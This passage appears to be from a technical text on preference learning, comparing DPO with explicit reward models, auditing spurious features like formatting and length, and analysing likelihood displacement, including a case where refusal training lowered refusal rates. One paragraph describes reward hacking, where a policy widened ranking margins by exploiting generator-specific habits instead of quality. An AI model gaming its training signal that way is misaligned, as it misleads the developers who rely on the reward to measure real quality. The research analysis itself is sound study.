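The experiment did not include PPO. The researchers turned the reward model into a policy by always choosing the item with the highest reward, without sampling or a divergence penalty. The theory therefore describes which features a reward model learns to score highly from a fixed set of pairs. It does not show how far PPO would exploit those scores, or what happens when the policy writes responses unlike any in the data.

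### Measuring how well a surface feature predicts the label

A simple audit asks how often someone could guess the label from one surface feature alone. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, define this accuracy for a feature f as

Acc_f = P(f(chosen) > f(rejected)) + ½ × P(f(chosen) = f(rejected))

For a yes-or-no feature, f is 1 if the response has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The second term covers pairs in which both responses have the same value, where the guess is random.

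Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs and f records whether a response contains bullet points. In 400 pairs only the chosen response has them, in 200 only the rejected response does, and in the other 400 the responses match. Counting each match as half correct, bullet points predict the label with an accuracy of 0.4 + 0.4/2 = 0.6, or 60%. An accuracy of 50% means the feature is uninformative on its own. Below 50%, the absence of the feature predicts the label, and Curci and colleagues report the accuracy for its absence instead.

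The measure is especially revealing when all the chosen responses come from one model and all the rejected ones from another. If the first model shows the feature in a share p_c of its responses and the second in a share p_r, then

Acc_f = ½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|

If the first model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, bullet points predict the label 70% of the time. Generating more pairs from the same two models does not change that figure.

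Differences within particular kinds of prompt can be larger than an overall figure suggests. Suppose the chosen model puts its final answer in a box for 90% of maths problems and 10% of science problems, while the rejected model does the reverse. With equal numbers of each, boxing predicts which response was chosen with only 50% accuracy overall, but with 90% accuracy within each subject, and a language model can easily identify the subject. The audit should therefore cover each type of prompt separately.

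Answer format can matter in the same way. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) applies the two-channel theory to data for updating a model's knowledge, treating facts as causal and style as spurious. Its data mix multiple-choice and free-text answers, which have different templates and typical lengths, so an audit of such data should separate the two formats.

### Preference pairs from two fixed models

Labelling the larger model's response as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected requires no annotator or judge. The Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 data built from two Qwen 3 models are labelled this way. The method is based on the delta learning hypothesis, which says that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if neither is especially good.

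To test it, Curci and colleagues started from the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. The original responses came from many models, and a language model had judged which were better. They kept the prompts but generated new responses, using one pair of models for each new dataset. They trained the fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B on each dataset with a length-normalised form of DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens.

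The average score across four benchmarks in instruction following, truthfulness and mathematics was 38.75% before preference training. Training on the original mix raised it by 4.80 points, while training on data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

| Source of chosen and rejected responses | Chosen response longer | Median difference in characters | Change in average score |
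|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix, ranked by a judge | 55% | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen 3 4B and 0.6B | 82% | 510 | +0.46 |
| Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B and 9B | 87% | 723 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B and 1B | 48% | 0 | −0.88 |
| OLMo 2 32B and 1B | 44% | −8 | −0.44 |

Length differences cannot explain the poor results. The two OLMo pairs had almost no length difference and still lowered the score, while the Qwen pairs had a large difference and raised it slightly. An audit that checked only length would not have flagged the worst-performing dataset.

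Formatting gave a clearer signal. For responses to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the researchers recorded 11 features such as boxed answers, bold text and numbered lists. They then trained a classifier on these features, excluding length, to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one, was 83% for an OLMo pair and 100% for another pair of models. At 100%, formatting alone separates chosen from rejected responses perfectly.

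During training, models also learned to rank the single-pair data about 27% more accurately than the original data, without a matching gain on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the policy widened its margins by using generator-specific habits instead of quality. That fits the evidence, but the two datasets also differed in other ways. The judge who labeled the original data could reject a larger model's answer when it was worse, whereas the size rule would label that answer as chosen. The responses also differed in quality.

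Poor tuning is a less likely explanation, because the researchers tried lower learning rates on the generated data after finding that higher ones did serious damage.

They tested the role of diversity more directly by drawing responses from nine models. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark performance and, without using a judge, always chose the response from the higher tier. Three of the four models they trained this way did better than the average for single pairs.

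| Trained model | Average gain, single pairs | Gain, nine models without a judge | Gain, original mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

For the first two models, greater diversity closed between a third and two fifths of the gap. The rest of the gap may come from the judge's ability to compare individual responses, or from differences in the responses themselves. Mixing generators also cannot remove a correlation that most models share. For example, if stronger models generally write longer answers, length will still predict the label.

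### Checking both channels

For a yes-or-no feature, Acc_f measures only the mean-difference channel. The feature's entry in μ is p_c − p_r, so an accuracy of 60% corresponds to a mean difference of 0.2, and 50% to zero. Curci and colleagues set 50% as the target for every spurious feature. In the log-linear theory, however, a feature that meets this target can still gain weight through its correlation with a causal feature. A feature can also gain no weight despite missing the target, as length does in the second row of the worked example.

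A fuller check fits a logistic regression to the differences between the chosen and rejected responses, both in surface features and in a separate measure of quality, such as whether a maths answer is correct. The weight on a surface feature then shows how much it helps predict the preference label after controlling for quality. For a log-linear policy with the same features, DPO does this same calculation.

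If the quality measure is noisy, this check will assign length some weight even when annotators ignored it, as in the hidden-quality example. Ideally, the developer would run the check on prompts with verifiable answers and treat results on other prompts as a warning.

A script can count bullet points, but identifying vagueness and unnecessary jargon requires judgment. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) handles these features by having a language model rewrite responses. For vagueness, the model first broadens an answer so that it touches on many aspects without enough detail. It then makes that version more precise at roughly the same length, so that length does not explain a preference between the two. For jargon, the model replaces technical terms with everyday language.

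Comparing an answer with a rewritten version can help show why a feature predicts the labels. For example, if jargon predicts the label in the original dataset, a developer can show annotators a technical answer and a plain version with the same content. If they prefer the technical version, they are rewarding jargon for its own sake. If they have no preference, jargon probably predicts the label because it tends to accompany better content.

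The test is harder to interpret for vagueness, because the vague rewrite leaves out detail that the reader may need. A preference for the precise version could reflect its quality, so only a preference for the vague version would be clear evidence of a bias.

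## Choosing where the reward is stored: a separate model or the policy itself

In the log-linear theory, an explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward rely on spurious features in the same proportions. Real networks compute the two rewards differently, so a reward model and a DPO policy can learn different things from the same preference pairs.

### Two ways to score a response

A language model's main network turns the text so far into a hidden representation, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers that reflects much of the text's meaning. The output layer then uses this list to score every token in the vocabulary, and those scores set the probabilities for the next token.

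An explicit reward model keeps the main network but replaces the output layer with a single list of weights, u. Its reward is

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

where h(x, y) is the hidden representation of the prompt and the whole response. The implicit reward keeps the output layer and adds up one term for each token in the response:

r(x, y) = β × Σ log(π(token | earlier text) / π_ref(token | earlier text))

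The explicit reward depends on a summary of the whole response, while the implicit reward depends on how far training has raised or lowered the probability of each word. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, the explicit reward's final layer has about 2,000 weights and the implicit reward's has 103 million (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*).

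### Why implicit rewards depend on particular words

When training raises the reward of one response, it also changes the rewards of others. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives this side effect for one gradient step on one preference pair. To simplify the mathematics, the paper assumes that only the final layer changes, so the hidden representations stay fixed.

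For an explicit reward model, the reward of a new response changes in proportion to

h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

The new response gains reward if its representation aligns more closely with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one, even if the new response shares no words with either.

For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from the chosen response, minus the same sum for the rejected response. Each term multiplies the hidden representations of the text before the two tokens, and then multiplies the result by a coefficient ρ. If the new response's token is a and the training response's token is b,

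ρ = [1 if a and b are the same token, otherwise 0] − p(a) − q(b) + Σ p(v) × q(v)

Here p is the model's next-token distribution at the point where b appears, q is its distribution at the point where a appears, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The coefficient is positive when a and b are the same token. It is often negative when they differ but each is likely in the other's place, because p(a) and q(b) are then large. Synonyms fit this description, so raising the reward of one wording can lower the reward of another with the same meaning.

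Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement. The policy answers "Yes" 45% of the time, "Sure" 45%, "No" 5%, and "Never" 5%. In the training pair, "Yes" is the chosen response and "No" is the rejected one. The last column of the table is the first coefficient minus the second, and the actual change in reward is a positive multiple of that difference.

| Answer | ρ with "Yes" | ρ with "No" | Change in implicit reward |
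|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.51 | −0.09 | +0.6 |
| No | −0.09 | 1.31 | −1.4 |
| Sure | −0.49 | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Never | −0.09 | 0.31 | −0.4 |

"Sure" and "Never" lose the same amount, so the implicit reward still ranks them equally. An explicit reward model would rank "Sure" higher after the same step if its representation of "Sure" is closer to "Yes" than to "No".

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for one-token responses. The implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50% however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank those pairs correctly if its hidden representations separate good answers from bad ones. With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than guessing, because paraphrases of chosen responses may lose reward while paraphrases of rejected ones gain it.

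### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

To test this, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that express agreement with a statement and four that express disagreement. They trained explicit and implicit reward models to score agreement higher, using four small language models and updating all layers. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were about 2% accurate, meaning they almost always ranked disagreement above agreement.

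The researchers then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on two ordinary preference datasets, UltraFeedback (general chat) and RewardMATH (solutions to maths problems). For chat, they tested the models on new wording by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the responses or translate them into French or Spanish. For maths, they used solutions from a different benchmark.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward accuracy | Implicit reward accuracy |
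|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward models generalised better to new wording, as expected from the gradients. But after training on chat, the implicit rewards were about 10 points more accurate on maths and code. Razin and colleagues do not determine why. So the choice depends partly on whether a developer expects new wording or new subjects.

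They also checked whether two other differences between the rewards explained the gap. The gap remained when they trained an explicit reward model on the representations at every token, and when they removed the reference policy from the implicit reward. Explicit reward models also separated the two responses in a pair more widely, relative to the overall spread of their scores. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that this makes reinforcement learning easier.

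Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had already found that the implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit reward on unfamiliar data. They trained three models on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. The explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of comparisons on the original dataset and in over 90% on the others, where the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

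However, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on chatbot conversations ranked pairs from two of the other datasets about 1 point more accurately with the implicit reward. The two studies' results also differ on familiar data. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the later study found a gap of 11 points, while Lin and colleagues found gaps of 0 to 3 points. They tuned the learning rate and number of passes through the data separately for each kind of reward, which may explain some of the difference.

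Because an explicit reward model can handle new wording, it can also extend any bias in the labels to new wording. If annotators favoured flattery, the model could learn to reward flattering phrases that never appeared in the training pairs, whereas an implicit reward would be more likely to favour the particular phrases that did. This is an inference from the gradients, since neither study tested flattery or length.

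### When a model is too limited

The two methods agree in the ideal case partly because each network can represent what it needs to learn. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analysed what happens when one or both networks cannot. They assumed unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and used the true reward to compare the final policies on the shared objective.

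| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy network represent the optimal policy? | Which method gives the better policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | They are equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good and sometimes better |
| No | No, and both can express the same rewards | They are equal, but online DPO can beat both |
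| No | No, and one can express more rewards than the other | Either can win |

If only the reward model is too limited, RLHF passes its errors on to the policy, while DPO can fit the optimal policy directly. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF finds the best policy the model can represent, but DPO may miss it. Online DPO does not always match RLHF in this second case, and Shi and colleagues give an example in which it fails even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate the RLHF objective.

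Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, explain how DPO can miss the best policy. They prove that DPO searches the rewards that the policy can express and picks the one that best predicts people's choices, weighting each pair of responses by how often the dataset compares it. These weights can change which response the policy favours, but only if the policy cannot express the true reward.

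Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It can therefore favour either of the first two responses over the other, but it cannot adjust the third independently. The reference policy has θ = 0.

Suppose β = 1 and nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The true reward difference for this pair is 1 and the implicit reward difference is θ, so DPO settles near θ = 1. This also makes the first response more probable than the second, even though the second is the best of the three.

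| Policy | θ | Probability of the best response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly comparing first and third | 1 | 9% | 1.85 |
| DPO, comparing all pairs equally often | −0.43 | 48% | 2.17 |
| RLHF | −1 | 66% | 2.42 |

DPO makes the policy worse than the reference here, even with unlimited data and accurate labels. RLHF avoids the problem because its reward model can learn all three rewards, even from rare comparisons. Policy optimisation then accounts for every response the policy might give.

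Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the DPO loss so that the fit is no longer limited to rewards the policy can express. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO. The worked example proves that DPO can fail in this way, but its policy has only one adjustable parameter, so it is weak evidence of how often the failure occurs in models with billions of parameters.

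Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), treating another GPT-2 model's scores as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block of layers and its scoring layer. RLHF did better than DPO when it had the true reward and a limited policy. DPO did better when only the reward model was limited, and also when both were, which the researchers attribute to an especially weak reward model. These runs used online DPO, so they are only indirect evidence about offline DPO.

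### How many preference pairs each method needs

The policy may be more likely than the reward model to be too limited for its task, because that task is harder. A reward model only has to score finished responses, but a policy generates them one token at a time, so its choice of each token must reflect how the rest of the response is likely to turn out.

Shi and colleagues express this with a quantity q for each token. The optimal policy multiplies the token's reference probability by exp(q/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the last token, q is the reward of the finished response. For any earlier token,

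q = β log E[exp(q_next / β)]

where the expectation is over the next token that the reference policy would write.

Suppose β = 1 and a response needs one more token. One ending gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. If the reference policy chooses them equally often, q for the token before the ending is log((e + 1)/2), or 0.62. If it chooses the better ending 90% of the time, q is 0.93. The policy has to learn different values even though the rewards are the same, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

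To show that this can increase the amount of data DPO needs, Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token responses. The first token has d features, but only k of them affect its reward, so a reward model needs k nonzero weights for this token. The policy's weights must also reflect the value of the second token, which can make all d of them nonzero.

They measured error as the average squared mistake in the reward difference between two responses. With n preference pairs, the bounds are

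reward model error: at most of order √(k log d / n)

DPO error: at least of order d / n

The table uses d = 10,000 and k = 10 and drops the constants from both formulas.

| Preference pairs, n | DPO, d/n | Reward model, √(k log d / n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The two formulas are equal when n = d² / (k log d), which is about 1.1 million pairs. With fewer pairs, DPO's minimum error is larger than the reward model's maximum. With more, the ranges overlap, so the result no longer shows which method is more accurate. Because the constants are unknown, the real crossover could be well above or below a million pairs.

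The reward model achieves its bound only with an extra penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. The analysis also fixes the second token's weights at their correct values. Razin and colleagues criticise the result for using an unusual form of reward model and a fitting method tailored to one particular reward. The result proves that DPO can need more data, but it can't be used to predict how much more a real model would need.

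Shi and colleagues also compared the two rewards on GPT-2-large, using between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs. One set of labels recorded which response was better, and the other recorded which was safer. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward outperformed the implicit one on both sets of labels, which is consistent with the theory.

### Whether judging is easier than writing

Methods that first train a reward model often produce better policies than DPO does from the same preference pairs, even though the reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than those pairs do. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, 2025) suggest that this happens because judging a response is easier than writing one. If a simple rule can recognise a good summary, a network may learn that rule from relatively few examples. Training can then search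 only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

They studied this by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO throughout to avoid comparing different optimisers. For the offline version, they trained the model directly on human preference pairs. For the online version, they trained an explicit reward model on the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries for each post, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. With GPT-4o as judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across a range of dataset sizes.

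Fresh summaries, as well as the reward model, could have contributed to this advantage. However, nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate, so extra samples alone had little effect.

The researchers then tested three predictions of their explanation.

If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should be enough. In one experiment, reward models of different sizes chose the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one brought no clear improvement.

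If online training helps because writing is difficult, it should help less when writing is easy. With two-word summaries, online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 point.

Finally, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. For this test, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. Online training brought no improvement, as predicted. Another plausible explanation is that the reward model was too inaccurate to help, because it had no access to the human-written summary for a new post.

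Razin and colleagues object that an implicit reward can rank responses correctly even if the policy rarely generates correct ones. They prove that the reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of δ while the policy's probability of giving a correct response grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy has a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving a correct response, the trained policy's chance can still be as low as 1 in 45 million.

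They confirmed this on the task of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. They trained both kinds of reward on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. On new networks, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate and the explicit reward 98.0%, but the policy behind the implicit reward never produced a correct route.

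The objection applies to how accurately the rewards rank responses. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may still affect the quality of the trained policies. But Swamy and colleagues had also used that difficulty to explain why explicit rewards ranked held-out summaries more accurately. The route-finding result weakens this explanation but does not rule it out, because a correct route is defined by a single exact rule, unlike a good summary.

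Dependence on particular words is a better-supported explanation for the difference in ranking accuracy. It does not obviously explain why the online advantage nearly disappeared for two-word summaries, since the theory predicts the same weakness even in one-token responses. Both causes may contribute.

### What an explicit reward model adds to iterative training

Iterative DPO is online DPO run in a few large rounds. Each round samples several new responses to every prompt and trains on the best- and worst-scoring ones. Comparing runs that score responses with the implicit reward to runs that use an explicit reward shows how much the explicit reward adds beyond the effect of new responses.

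Lin and colleagues made this comparison with a 2-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval. After offline DPO, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1%. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% with an explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when training Pythia-2.8B on dialogues from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They used a larger reward model to produce the training labels and evaluate the results. The table gives the average win rate against the starting model's responses and the dataset's chosen responses.

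| Method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% |
| Iterative DPO with the implicit reward | 66.8% |
| Iterative DPO with an explicit reward model | 72.7% |
| DP3O, without fresh responses | 68.0% |
| Iterative DP3O | 74.3% |

Of the 9.4-point advantage of standard iterative DPO over offline DPO, 5.9 points came from replacing the implicit reward with an explicit one.

The researchers' own method, DP3O, trains a reward model on the original pairs, then uses that model's preference probabilities as soft labels for DPO. It achieved half of iterative DPO's advantage over offline DPO without generating any new responses. Training took 1.55 hours, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO and 0.92 for offline DPO. Copying the reward model's scores instead of its probabilities, as in earlier work on reward distillation, gave a win rate of 64.6%.

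The design may have favoured explicit rewards, because the larger model that defined the true preferences was also an explicit reward model. In another test, the researchers used a language model's judgments as the true preferences. Their explicit reward model was 82% accurate, and DP3O still improved the policy, but they did not report an implicit reward's accuracy for comparison.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that implicit rewards do worse because they memorise individual labels more easily. To test this, they assigned the labels in HH-RLHF at random and trained both kinds of reward on Pythia-1.4B. The implicit reward learned the random labels almost perfectly, while the explicit reward did no better than guessing. They trained for three passes through the data at ten times the learning rate of the main DPO runs, which made memorisation easier. The test therefore shows that implicit rewards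 can memorise noise, but not how much they do so in ordinary training. An explicit reward model that resists random labels can still learn a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

The benefit of an explicit reward model also depends on the quality of its training labels. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, with average win rates of 54% and 49%, while DP3O reached 60%. When they reversed 45%, offline DPO scored 38% and DP3O 40%, but iterative DPO fell to 19% after its first round and 11% after its third. The reward model was too inaccurate to choose good responses, and each new round trained the policy on more of its mistakes.

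## Training with a contrastive loss and how it fails

Most of DPO's failures arise because its loss depends only on how likely the policy makes the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The loss can keep falling while both responses become less likely and a different response becomes more likely than either.

### One DPO update

For each preference pair, the training code needs four log-probabilities: those of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy, and the same two under the reference policy. The reference policy never changes, so developers can compute its values once, before training starts. Partway through training with β = 0.1, the numbers for one pair might look like this:

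| Response | Policy | Reference policy | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −40 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Rejected | −65 | −45 | −20 | −2.0 |

The margin is 1.8, which gives a loss of 0.15. The update then moves the policy's weights in the direction

β × σ(−margin) × [∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights increases a quantity fastest. The bracket therefore pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor σ(−margin) scales this push. It equals the probability of the opposite label under the implicit rewards: 0.5 at the start of training, 0.14 at a margin of 1.8, and 0.88 at a margin of −2. Pairs that the policy ranks against their label therefore have the most influence, and some of these pairs are mislabeled.

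Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without this weight, raising the chosen log-probability and lowering the rejected one. The resulting model kept repeating the word "when" on summarisation. A log-probability has no lower limit, so this version can keep reducing its loss indefinitely by making rejected responses less likely. In DPO, the gradient shrinks as the margin grows.

The weight does not determine which response's log-probability changes. In the table, the chosen response is about a seventh as likely as under the reference policy. The loss would be the same if the chosen response's log-probability had risen by 18 and the rejected response's had not changed.

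### Settings and variants

How far the policy moves depends largely on β, the learning rate and the number of epochs. A smaller β lets the policy move further before the gradient shrinks. To reach a margin of 2, the log-ratio must move by 20 at β = 0.1 but only by 4 at β = 0.5. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and the number of epochs sets how many times training passes through the data. Real runs stop short of the optimum, so these two settings also limit the policy's movement, whatever the value of β. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 64.

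DPO can be sensitive to these choices. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained the Phi-3 Medium model on safety and helpfulness data across a grid of settings. At their best settings, DPO and two length-normalised methods earned similar scores from a separate reward model. But DPO scored much lower at its 75th-percentile setting than at its best, and many DPO runs barely improved on the starting model. A comparison that uses a single default setting for DPO may therefore reflect tuning more than the method itself.

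Many variants change the loss. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two common ones:

- SimPO drops the reference policy and compares the responses' average log-probabilities per token, with a fixed target margin.
- KTO learns from single responses with a "good" or "bad" label instead of from pairs.

Changing the loss seems to matter less than the number of variants would suggest. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths with 20 contrastive losses, running each five times. None was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse. However, the significance test was so strict that a variant 4.1 points ahead of DPO missed the threshold, so the result does not prove that all the losses are equally good. The ranking also changed with model size. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8% and DPO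 83.9%.

### Probability can move to responses outside the data

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives A and B equally often and never gives C. The dataset contains one pair, in which A is chosen and B rejected. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) uses this case to show what the DPO loss does not constrain. The table compares two policies at β = 0.1.

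| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | β × divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Mostly A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.064 |
| Mostly C | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.490 | infinite |

Both trained policies give A 99 times as often as B, so their DPO losses are identical. PPO's objective differs between them because its divergence penalty covers every response the policy gives. The reference policy never gives C, so the penalty is infinite for any policy that does.

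Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach from a best-fitting reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that the reverse is false. Their proof that the reverse is false relies on C having a reference probability of exactly zero. A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so the penalty is finite and the equivalence between the two losses covers every DPO solution.

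If the reference policy gives C 0.1% of the time, for instance, the penalty for the mostly-C policy is about 0.60. With a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, PPO's objective is higher for the mostly-C policy than for the mostly-A one only if the reward model scores C above about 1.6. So the penalty protects PPO against moderate errors in the reward model but not large ones. DPO's loss has no term for C.

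C can gain probability because responses share the network's weights, so the changes that separate A from B also alter C's score.

Xu and colleagues saw this in a small experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, where the data covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some uncovered responses too highly, but PPO kept them unlikely. The researchers attribute this to the divergence penalty.

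Training on the policy's own responses may help preserve a model's output format even without the penalty. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), DPO broke a strict output format at low β, while GRPO kept it in every output even at β = 0, which removes the penalty. GRPO scores responses that the policy has just written, so its reward can discourage a broken output as soon as one appears.

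The DPO loss cannot show this failure. The warning signs are falling log-probabilities for both responses in held-out pairs, and sampled outputs with faults that appear in neither the chosen nor the rejected training responses.

### The chosen response can become less likely

Training with a contrastive loss can move probability from the chosen response to other responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. They call it benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, such as rewordings, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Displacement is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the chosen and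 rejected responses towards zero.

The output layer holds a vector for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with the hidden representation of the prompt. When the answer is a single token, training moves that representation in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share, and training may raise a different token's score more than the chosen token's.

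Suppose the chosen answer is "No" and the rejected one is "Never". Each token has an invented vector of two numbers. The first measures how strongly the token expresses disagreement, and the second measures how plain it is. The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (−1, 1). The table shows a step of size 1 in that direction, with the token vectors held fixed.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
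|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 0 | 85% | 53% |
| Never | (2, 0) | −2 | 5% | 0.4% |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +2 | 10% | 46% |

The step succeeds by DPO's measure, since "No" goes from 17 to 126 times as likely as "Never". But most of the lost probability goes to "Yes".

Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, and repeated this with ten prompts. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over the ten prompts.

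| Model | Chosen and rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 99% → 3% | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 98% → 39% | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 65% → 44% | "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 85% → 1% | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

The displacement was harmless when the two answers had opposite meanings, but when they had similar meanings, some of the probability went to an answer that meant the opposite. IPO gave similar results, so bounding the margin does not prevent the problem.

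For longer responses, the researchers derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score. Let H be the sum of the hidden representations from which the model predicts each token of a response. Then

CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − H(chosen) · H(chosen)

A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the score range, the ranking of the groups by CHES matched the ranking by displacement exactly. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

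The score also depends on length. In current models, the hidden representations of different responses nearly always point in broadly similar directions, so a longer rejected response gives a larger H(rejected) and a higher score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. This suggests that training on short chosen answers and long rejected ones to correct verbosity may make the short answers less likely too, although Razin and colleagues did not test that.

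### When safety training reduces refusals

Displacement was most harmful when Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses from each model to each unsafe prompt and labeled refusals as preferred over answers. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model chose the preferred one.

After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on new prompts. The training aimed only to increase refusals, so the drop was not a trade-off with helpfulness. As with "No" and "Never", the pairs compared two responses with the same meaning. Choosing the preferred refusal at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choice of refusal did not cause the drop.

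Pairs of two refusals alone caused the drop, as did pairs of two harmful answers alone. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response, prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general chat ability, so displacement in that setting may usually be benign.

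### What later work adds about displacement

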